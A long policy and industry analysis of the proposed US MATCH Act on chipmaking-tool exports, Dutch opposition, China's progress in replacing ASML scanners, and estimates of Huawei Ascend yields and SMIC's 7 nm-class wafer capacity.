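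Baumgartner then offered the Foreign Affairs Committee a rewritten text, the House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives the government 90 days to identify the critical tools and factories, and 240 days to persuade the allies. In June, Baumgartner offered nearly the same text for the House's defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Both texts allow one extension of up to 60 days if an ally is already taking concrete steps. Reports in late November, including Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), still gave the deadline as 150 days, so the Senate's version may have kept the original one.

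The difference affects how much China could buy in the meantime. If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, a 150-day window would close in late May 2027, while 240 days plus the 60-day extension would last until late October. The June text mentions the risk that China will stockpile critical tools during the extension, and requires the government to report what it has done to prevent this.

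Exporters would need a licence to send critical tools anywhere in China, and the government would refuse it by default. This would remove much of the advantage of owning a second factory or founding a new subsidiary, at least for the tools on the list. The June text exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run. For other goods, it applies special restrictions to "key" facilities, which include any factory that makes advanced chips, any site of a Chinese toolmaker, and the restricted sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which an earlier defence act singles out.

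The House texts of the bill require a licence for servicing, although reports often describe the bill as a ban. The difference may matter little in practice, because the government would also have to certify to Congress that it judges servicing applications by the same standard as exports. The June text defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether provided on site or remotely. An ASML technician in the Netherlands would also need a licence to explain a fault over the phone.

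To reach allied companies that don't comply, the texts would extend the controls to foreign products that contain any amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The government could also restrict essential American components in the machines and remove the exemptions that the Netherlands and Japan now have. If an ally later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own for exports from that country. The act would expire after five years.

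### The case for it and its path through Congress

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that the present controls let China buy from allies what it can't buy from the United States and can't build itself. Their argument is also partly commercial. The title of the Senate sponsors' announcement, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, continues with a promise to level the playing field for American technology companies. Both House texts also forbid the government to grant an extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

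The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the bill on 22 April. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that China couldn't make its own chips without these tools and probably wouldn't be able to for years. His claim is plausible for new factories that need machines China can't yet make, but too strong for existing factories, which already have their machines.

Supporters then attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year, so that the Act wouldn't need separate votes in both chambers. In July the Senate's managers planned to include it with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which Senator Banks's office republished. In August three conservative groups urged the House leadership to keep all three bills, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the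 Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The MATCH Act's inclusion in the defence bill still seemed uncertain on 8 December, when IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might slip to 2027. But the negotiated defence bill that Congress released that evening included it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of reports by the *South China Morning Post*, Bloomberg and others. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days, but as of 9 December they weren't law.

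### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act since the spring. By late June cabinet members had travelled to Washington twice to discuss it, as NL Times reported in *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". He said the government's main priority was to get the act removed from the defence bill, because attaching it to that bill had made it much more likely to pass. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also reported that ten Dutch lawmakers had proposed a motion calling on the government to ask the European Commission to publicly reject the act's reach.

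The Dutch government objects to Washington making the decision as much as to the limits on what ASML may sell. The Netherlands has itself restricted EUV and advanced immersion machines, but Sjoerdsma complains that Washington would now impose further restrictions without Dutch consent. According to Huxiu, the Dutch government also criticises the United States for restricting its allies' machines while still allowing some sales of powerful AI chips to China. If the act passes, the government intends to lobby Washington not to enforce it against Dutch exports. Sjoerdsma had talks planned in Washington for 9 and 10 December, as the House was taking up the bill.

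A complete ban on the affected sales and services would also reduce ASML's revenue by 14–15% and its operating profit by 16–17%, according to a Bank of America estimate cited by Huxiu. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. The bank's estimate is lower than China's total share of ASML's revenue, probably because ASML could keep supplying foreign-owned factories and selling simpler machines. The loss would hurt ASML, but it could survive because most of its customers are outside China, so the dispute is more about sovereignty than about the company's existence.

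### What a servicing ban would do to existing factories

Scanners need regular maintenance. Parts of the laser wear out, lenses and stages drift, and engineers have to recalibrate the machine to keep new patterns lined up with old ones. ASML's customers do some of this work themselves, but they depend on the company for many parts, software and diagnosing difficult faults.

Supporters and opponents of a servicing ban disagree about how much of this China could replace. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that a ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says other technicians could take over the work. In his view, a ban would force China to build its own maintenance industry, and the West would permanently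 lose the influence that servicing gives it. Both have an interest in the answer, and neither has published data on how long a scanner in China keeps running without ASML.

Earlier cases suggest that withdrawing engineers does most harm while a factory is installing its machines and learning to use them. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, was still preparing for mass production when the United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled. YMTC already had a working factory when it lost American support in October 2022, and it has continued to produce and improve its memory chips. SMIC lost the same support and still went from N+2 to N+3 within about three years. However, SMIC and YMTC could still get some help from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so their experience probably understates what a joint ban would do.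 The MATCH Act is meant to end that help.

A factory that loses support for its scanners might make up the lost output by bringing in scanners from a factory for older chips. As a rough calculation, suppose that a wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and that each scanner achieves 60% of the 212,000 wafer passes a month that ASML's rated speed would allow. Eight scanners could then handle about 20,000 wafers a month. If the loss of support reduced the 60% to 40%, they could handle only about 13,600. Four more scanners would restore the original output, a small number compared with the 343 in China.

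Moving machines wouldn't always be so easy, because many of the 343 belong to memory makers or foreign companies, and older models may not align layers well enough for N+3's many cuts. Poor alignment could also reduce an N+3 line's output long before its scanners break down. A poorly calibrated scanner can run at full speed and still put cuts in the wrong place, so the factory would process as many wafers but get fewer working dies. The finest layers would suffer first, and the same scanner might still be good enough for 28 nm chips.

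The loss would also depend on spare parts. Chinese factories can store spares and take them from less useful machines, but both reserves shrink over time. Etching and deposition tools, which SMIC uses heavily for its spacers, also need regular replacement parts. For these tools, the bill would mainly cut off Japanese suppliers, since US rules already restrict the American ones. China is further along in replacing these tools than scanners.

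A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce advanced output gradually over a few years and delay new lines almost at once. The size of the loss would depend on whether Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines before the spare parts ran out. The ban on new scanners is easier to assess. It wouldn't reduce SMIC's current output, but once the machines in storage were in use, SMIC could add lithography capacity only by moving scanners from other lines, increasing each scanner's output or buying Chinese replacements.

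## Replacing foreign chipmaking tools

Without foreign machines, Chinese chipmakers can expand only as fast as Chinese toolmakers can equip them. Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Since the end of 2025, companies adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese makers. But the domestic share varies greatly between types of machine, and a wafer has to pass through all of them.

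| Tool or material | Chinese makers | Domestic share | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Naura, AMEC | Over 40% | Volume production, including memory |
| Deposition | Naura | Over 40% | Volume production, including memory |
| Inspection and measurement | SiCarrier, among others | 25% | No breakdown by process |
| Lithography | SMEE, AMIES, Aishengna | 18% | Mostly packaging and older chips |
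| DUV photoresist | Small suppliers | Below 1% | Marginal |

### Etching, deposition, inspection and photoresist

SMIC needs etching and deposition machines for the spacers in N+3's finest layers, so good Chinese versions would help. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker and now ranked fifth in the world, took in 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

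The memory maker YMTC has gone furthest in using such machines. It bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers until 2022 and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). YMTC increases the capacity of its flash memory mainly by stacking more layers, which depends more on etching and deposition than on very fine lithography, so its success provides little evidence about scanners.

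The industry figures don't separate 28 nm lines from 7 nm-class ones, so a 40% share of purchases doesn't mean Chinese machines do 40% of the etching on N+3. They could be doing much less, because a foundry risks more by using an unproven machine on its most difficult process.

Inspection and measurement machines look for defects and check the size and position of each pattern. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with reported ties to Huawei, exhibited about 30 tools in March 2025, some of them for measurement, but this doesn't show that any factory relies on them. A production line with poor inspection would still run, but engineers would take longer to find out why dies fail.

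Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist, or light-sensitive film, that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A factory uses up photoresist every day and can't store it indefinitely, so a Japanese embargo could stop production much sooner than a ban on new machines.

### Lithography before 2026

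Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has tried to build advanced scanners since 2002. Its most advanced product on the market is a dry scanner for 90 nm chips. SMEE has said this machine is in mass production, but *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a study by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes its sales as negligible. SMEE did find customers for simpler lithography machines used in packaging, and in 2025 it moved that business into a separate company, AMIES.

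Most public information about SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner is rumour. In December 2023, a shareholder announced online that the machine existed, then quickly deleted the post. Two years later, a government order for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number set off new speculation. TrendForce reported that a Chinese trade site had checked and found that the machine ordered was a less advanced scanner using 248 nm light.

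### The immersion machines of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV scanners. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), later identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and about $1 billion in registered capital, and has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier.

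The Financial Times gave a different account in September, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. It reported that Yuliangsheng builds the machines, Huawei coordinates and finances the suppliers, and the target is 12 scanners by the end of 2026. The 12 may include Aishengna's five, or the two reports may describe separate efforts. None of the companies has clarified this.

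Many reports say that China is "mass-producing" these scanners, which is easy to misread as mass production of chips. There are four stages between a finished scanner and its use on a process like N+3:

| Stage | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First delivery | Reported: five machines by the end of July |
| Validation in a factory | Reported: tests at SMIC since September 2025, and on Huawei's lines |
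| Volume production of 28 nm chips | None |
| 7 nm-class multi-patterning | None; this is the developers' aim |

The delivery figure comes from DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Validation is thus the furthest documented stage, and the only sources for it are anonymous. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) adds that engineers are testing the machine on less complex chips, while SMIC and others still rely on ASML for production. A new DUV scanner usually needs at least a year of adjustment in the factory, according to an earlier TrendForce summary, so machines delivered in mid-2026 would be ready in the second half of 2027 if all went well.

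The scanners also contain foreign parts. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders said the lenses could be available second-hand in China. Other critical parts come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). The light source is another weakness because Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate that market. RSLaser, a Chinese company with funding from Huawei, is trying to catch up.

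SMEE said in November that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its front-end machines, and that these are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). Even if that is true of the immersion scanner, the percentage is a poor measure of independence, because a scanner whose only foreign part is its lens still can't go into series production without a supply of lenses.

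### Why a 28 nm scanner may fail at 7 nm

With self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the main obstacle is probably placing the cuts accurately after the lines are formed, rather than resolution, because SAQP starts from coarse lines. In imec's example with wires at a 32 nm pitch, overlay error and random variation in the cuts together had to stay within 8 nm, a quarter of the pitch.

A 28 nm chip tolerates much larger errors. Its finest wires are about 90 nm apart, so a quarter of the pitch would be roughly 22 nm. Real limits are tighter on some layers, but a scanner could clearly be accurate enough for these wires without being accurate enough for the cuts on N+3. Tom's Hardware gives an overlay of 2.5 nm for ASML's current immersion machines. Aishengna hasn't published a figure. The less advanced SMEE scanner that the government ordered in 2025 had a specified overlay of 15 nm, which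 alone is almost twice imec's allowance.

SMIC would also have to combine Chinese and Dutch machines. Every lens distorts the image slightly, so two layers line up best when the same machine, or one with nearly the same distortions, prints both. If SMIC printed the lines with an ASML scanner and the cuts with a Chinese one, the difference between their lenses would add to the overlay error.

A machine with a slightly higher error rate could be acceptable for a simple chip but spoil too many dies on N+3, which needs so many exposures that small error rates add up. As an illustration, if each of the roughly 15 exposures for the four lowest wiring layers spoiled 1% of the dies, about 86% would survive (0.99¹⁵). If each spoiled 3%, only about 63% would.

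The light source affects quality as well as speed. If its power fluctuates, some areas of the film receive too much light and others too little. This changes the width of the printed lines, which adds to pitch walk in SAQP. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at high power is difficult.

Tom's Hardware points out that five machines are less than 4% of the 130 or so immersion scanners that ASML delivers in a year, but ASML supplies the whole world, so the comparison makes the Chinese programme look smaller than it is. On the earlier assumptions of 50 immersion exposures per wafer and 127,000 wafer passes a month per ASML scanner, 20 machines of ASML's standard could support about 51,000 advanced wafers a month. If lower throughput and uptime cut each machine's output to a quarter of that, they could still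 support nearly 13,000. The 20 planned for 2027 would therefore matter a great deal if they worked well enough for N+3, even divided among three companies, which makes their quality a bigger uncertainty than their number.

ASML's history suggests how long the improvement could take. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008 or 2009. In 2015, ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, which is good enough for 7 nm production. It spent those six or seven years mostly improving alignment, speed and reliability.

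A Chinese scanner could help SMIC's advanced lines before it reaches that standard. If it can print a chip's coarse layers or take over some 28 nm production, SMIC can move ASML scanners from that work to the cuts on N+3.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. It used two methods, both based on ASML's history, to estimate when Chinese immersion DUV scanners would enter large-scale commercial use for 7 nm production and when Chinese EUV scanners would do so for 5 nm production.

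The industry-level method measures how long the global industry took to reach 7 nm production and adds that time to the start of China's effort. Thirty years passed between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. China's effort began with SMEE in 2002, which gives 2032. The method can also count from the first scanners that used 248 nm light. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and SMEE shipped its first in 2011, which gives 2038.

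The product-level method starts from the ASML machine most similar to China's best one. The AI Futures Project judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be similar to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC used immersion scanners for commercial 7 nm chips three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach the equivalent milestones in 2033 and 2036.

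| Milestone | Industry-level method | Product-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

For EUV, the industry-level method uses the 23 years between the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. The estimate is a range because it is unclear whether China's effort began in 2015 or 2021. The product-level method compares the Chinese prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

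The July deliveries don't contradict the AI Futures Project's forecast, though ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented them as an embarrassment for it. A handful of machines in validation is far from large-scale use at 7 nm. The AI Futures Project had already taken into account Yuliangsheng's prototype and plan to start mass production in 2027. It had also advised readers to ignore announcements and watch whether chipmakers were using domestic scanners on real wafers. Twenty machines in regular use on production lines by the end of 2027 would be a good reason to make the forecast dates earlier.

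A better objection to the method is that ASML's 30 years include many years when nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips, because the industry had to work through earlier nodes first. SMIC already runs a 7 nm-class process on ASML machines, so a Chinese toolmaker has a customer that knows exactly what the scanner must do and can compare it with a working one. The AI Futures Project lists other reasons for faster progress, including published research, espionage, former ASML employees, state money and AI tools for engineering. It also lists reasons for slower progress, such as inexperienced suppliers and chipmakers that prefer ASML's machines. It treats its dates as a starting point to adjust, and they can't be much more than that because they are based on a single company's history.

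Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV. They expect China to produce immersion scanners in high volume between 2028 and 2031, but no EUV machines within a decade. Their dates could differ from the AI Futures Project's mostly because the two forecasts use different milestones. A scanner can sell in high volume for making 28 nm chips years before it is accurate enough for 7 nm. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, but that its EUV machines would not yet be ready for commercial use.

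### Chinese EUV prototypes

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine nearly fills a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it hasn't made a working chip. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and from the second-hand market. Former ASML engineers were essential to the project, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart to copy them. The government wants the machine to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

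The light source is also far from ASML's standard. ASML's machines fire a laser at tin droplets, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Lin Nan, a former ASML researcher, leads a team whose laser source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology creates the plasma with an electrical discharge and has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines, and lower power makes each exposure take longer. Tsinghua University is working on a particle accelerator as a source, but the ring would be 100 to 150 metres around and the project is still academic.

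In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and no evidence had become public by late July, when *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) discussed the case. The paper argues that a complete machine would help Chinese engineers understand its components and some design choices, but wouldn't give them the suppliers, maintenance skills or experience of making all the parts work together. ASML's own progress supports this, since TSMC didn't use EUV in volume production until about a decade after ASML delivered prototypes to customers in 2007 and 2008. SemiWiki's forecast of an EUV version of N+4 as early as 2028 therefore looks very optimistic.

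### Whether controls speed up substitution

ASML argues that stricter controls would create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, accepts controls on the most advanced technology but says a country with no hope of buying machines will double or triple its own efforts. He points out that ASML has had almost 100% of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years, according to 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026). In his view, selling older machines keeps China dependent. Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same argument against the MATCH Act in October.

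ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but some people without that interest agree. Lin Qingyuan thinks restrictions could push chipmakers to work with local suppliers, who would then improve much faster. Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports a similar view that ASML's dominance is safe from Chinese machines unless the United States intervenes.

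Supporters of controls can reply that China wanted to make its own scanners long before any country refused to sell them to it. The Chinese government put SMEE in charge of a national scanner project in 2002, started another programme in 2008 and made EUV a goal in 2015. The Dutch government did not let ASML's licence to export EUV scanners to China lapse until 2019.

China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking tools before the controls, but its early programmes had very little success. SMEE discontinued its 248 nm scanner in the 2010s because few customers wanted it. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Chipmakers had no reason to accept lower yields from a Chinese scanner while they could buy a better one from ASML, and the toolmakers couldn't improve their machines without the chipmakers' test wafers.

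The controls changed that calculation, and the timing fits ASML's argument fairly well. SiCarrier dates from 2021, the year after Huawei lost access to TSMC, Yuliangsheng from 2022 and Aishengna from 2023. The domestic share of equipment purchases more than tripled in the three years after 2022. Chinese toolmakers progressed faster in etching and deposition, where American companies had to withdraw, than in lithography, where ASML could still sell many machines. Part of this difference must have other causes, since scanners are harder to build and Beijing's purchasing quotas would have helped Chinese toolmakers even without the controls.

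Chipmakers that expect a ban on foreign machines seem to buy them in advance, which gives them time to wait for Chinese ones to improve. *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that ASML's sales in China rose by 109% in a single quarter in 2026, while Congress was considering the MATCH Act. CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion. The bill may not have caused the jump in sales, since quarterly sales fluctuate and customers order scanners long before delivery, but the jump is consistent with the buying before earlier bans.

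Controls have therefore probably sped up substitution, mainly by giving Chinese toolmakers customers, but that doesn't make them counterproductive. Suppose a complete ban brought forward the arrival of Chinese scanners for 7 nm production from 2035 to 2032. Chinese chipmakers would gain three years of domestic supply, but until 2032 they would have only the machines they already owned. Supporters of a ban care most about the years before 2032, while Fouquet is more concerned about the years after, when ASML would have lost both the market and its influence.

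## From wafers to working logic dies

The number of machines limits how many wafers SMIC can start, but an accelerator designer needs working dies. A wafer that would yield more than 300 good phone processors might yield only 14 good dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

### Dies per wafer and yield

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately

dies per wafer ≈ π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

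where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a die of 665 mm², this gives 106 − 26 = 80.

The simplest model of yield is the Poisson model:

yield = exp(−D × A)

D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per unit area, so D × A is the average number of fatal defects per die. If defects land randomly and independently, exp(−D × A) is the probability that a die has none.

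Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size with the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of these dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 per cm². With the same density, the two Ascend dies compare as follows:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Average fatal defects per die | 1.73 | 1.04 |
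| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die packages per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| Wafer starts per month (wspm) for a million packages a year | 11,700 | 3,300 |

The last row ignores losses in packaging. The smaller die gives Huawei about 3.5 times as many packages per wafer, but each 950 contains only 800 mm² of logic, compared with 1,330 mm² in a 910C. The area of working silicon per wafer therefore rises by a factor of about 2.1.

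These results depend heavily on the assumption that 70% of the phone dies work. If 60% worked, the same formula would give a yield of 8% for the 910C's dies, and if 80% worked, it would give 34%, about four times as much. The 950 is also made on N+3, a newer process than the N+2 used for the Kirin 9020, so its defect density could be higher.

The Poisson model tends to be too pessimistic about large dies because real defects cluster. Several defects on one die ruin only that die and leave others clean. Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary:

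yield = ((1 − exp(−D × A)) ÷ (D × A))²

If the defect density D is set so that the phone die still yields 70%, Murphy's model gives yields of 22% for the 910C's dies and 38% for the 950's.

Switching off faulty parts makes a much bigger difference. An accelerator contains many identical computing cores, so a chip with a broken core can be sold with that core disabled and slightly lower performance. Suppose that the cores cover 60% of the die and that Huawei accepts up to two defects in them. On a 665 mm² die, the other 40% of the area has a 50% chance of being free of defects, and the cores have a 91% chance of containing no more than two. The yield would then be 46% instead of 18%. For a 400 mm² die, it would be 64% instead of 35%. The 60% and the limit of two are invented for this example, but the difference in yield shows why a yield figure means little unless it is clear whether it includes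 dies with disabled cores.

### Published yields

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes accelerator yields, so the figures in circulation come from banks and anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a claim that only a fifth of Ascend 910B chips worked. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a 40% yield for the 910C, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, and TechPowerUp (2025) adds that the yield had doubled within a year. Mizuho and Morgan Stanley made their own estimates, which appear respectively in Saleem's *Mizuho* and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The lowest recent figure is Bloomberg's for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

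| Period | Chip | Yield | Origin | Wspm for a million 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About early 2024 | Ascend 910B | 20% | Anonymous sources | 10,400 |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Financial Times | 5,200 |
| 2025 | Ascend 910 series | About 30% | Mizuho | 6,900 |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% | Morgan Stanley | 6,900 |
| 2027 (forecast) | Ascend 910B | 70% | Morgan Stanley | 3,000 |
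| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg | – |

The last column assumes 80 dies per wafer and two dies per package.

Tom's Hardware doubted the earliest figure, partly because the original reporter might have misunderstood what it referred to. It could have meant dies without any defect, dies good enough to sell, or finished packages. Cambricon's figure counts dies that miss their speed or voltage target as failures, though Tom's Hardware notes that the company could still use some of them in lesser products. Tom's Hardware also objected that making a chip at a 20% yield would be financially unreasonable. This objection is weaker, because the Financial Times reported that the Ascend line first became profitable at about 40%, so Huawei must have accepted losses before then.

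Taken at face value, a yield of 20% on a 665 mm² die means 0.24 fatal defects per cm², and 40% means 0.14. A phone processor made with the same process would yield 72% or 83%, respectively. Epoch AI's assumption of 70% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the published estimates. However, if the 40% included dies with disabled cores, it would also be compatible with Epoch AI's defect density.

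Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70% yield by 2027 looks ambitious because, without rescued dies, SMIC would have to remove about 70% of its fatal defects in two years. Reuters was still reporting in March 2026 that analysts considered SMIC's 7 nm yields weak, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). The sources assign all the chips in the table to SMIC's N+2 or second-generation 7 nm process, so the figures don't show how well the Ascend 950 yields on N+3.

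The estimate for the 910C has another problem. Tsai and Li describe the 910C as a chip from SMIC's N+2 process, but many 910Cs contained dies that SMIC didn't make.

### The dies from TSMC

In 2024, four years after losing direct access to TSMC, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. The 910B uses one of these dies, and the 910C uses two.

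The two estimates agree fairly well. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take about 36,000 wafers if every die worked, or about 52,000 if 70% did. The price would be roughly $9,700 to $13,800 per wafer. At a yield of 40%, SMIC would have needed about 91,000 wafers to make as many dies, or 7,500 a month for a year.

Teardowns exposed the arrangement, first in the 910B and later in the 910C. In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) said it had completed its first analyses of the 910C's components, but it gave the results only to subscribers. The public evidence comes from the teardown that Epoch AI cites. One sample can't show what share of all 910Cs used TSMC's dies, but the size of the stockpile suggests the share was large.

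Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Those shipments would have required about two million dies. The TSMC stockpile alone could have supplied that many, with some 900,000 left over before packaging losses. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so the supply of logic dies probably did not limit Huawei's output in 2025.

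Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of dies to run out within nine months of September 2025, or by about June 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei uses up the rest in 2026. Its estimate of 430,000 more 910Cs that year would take 860,000 dies, close to the number left, although Epoch AI based that estimate on Huawei's stock of memory. Once the stockpiled dies are gone, Huawei's output depends on how many wafers Chinese factories can process.

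### How many 7 nm-class wafers

Patel and colleagues made the most detailed public forecast of SMIC's capacity and described the forecast as conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published a much lower figure for current production and a much higher target. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compares these numbers with estimates from the bank UBS.

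| Published | Origin | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| February 2026 | Nikkei | China's production at 7 nm and 5 nm | Under 20,000; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| Early 2026 | UBS | China's "advanced" factories | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |

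The UBS figures are the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware treats them as total capacity and thinks they include 22 nm and 28 nm lines, in which case 7 nm-class capacity would be considerably lower. But UBS wrote of "capacity expansion", so it may have meant the capacity factories add each year. This reading fits the target better. If China added 30,000–50,000 in 2025 and 50,000–60,000 in 2026, another year at the 2026 rate would bring the three-year total to 130,000–170,000. If the figures were totals, China would have to nearly triple its capacity in 2027 alone to reach the target.

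The gap between Nikkei's 20,000 and SemiAnalysis's 45,000 matters more. Part of it could be the difference between the wafers a factory starts and those it could start with all its machines running. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key tools early and might not be able to use them in 2026 because it still lacked the equipment that goes with them. An analyst who estimates capacity by counting machines may include a scanner that is idle for this reason.

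Zhao also said that SMIC expected to add capacity for about 40,000 300 mm wafers a month during 2026, across all its processes, which helps to test the estimates. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, as TrendForce noted, that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. Doubling from 20,000 wafers a month would take half of the planned addition, while doubling from 45,000 would take more than all of it. So unless SMIC converted existing lines, either it was starting from well below 45,000 or it wasn't going to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. The smaller increase that Patel and colleagues forecast, from 45,000 to 60,000, would fit, but it would use more than a third of the new capacity, and Tom's Hardware expects much of the new capacity to go to older processes.

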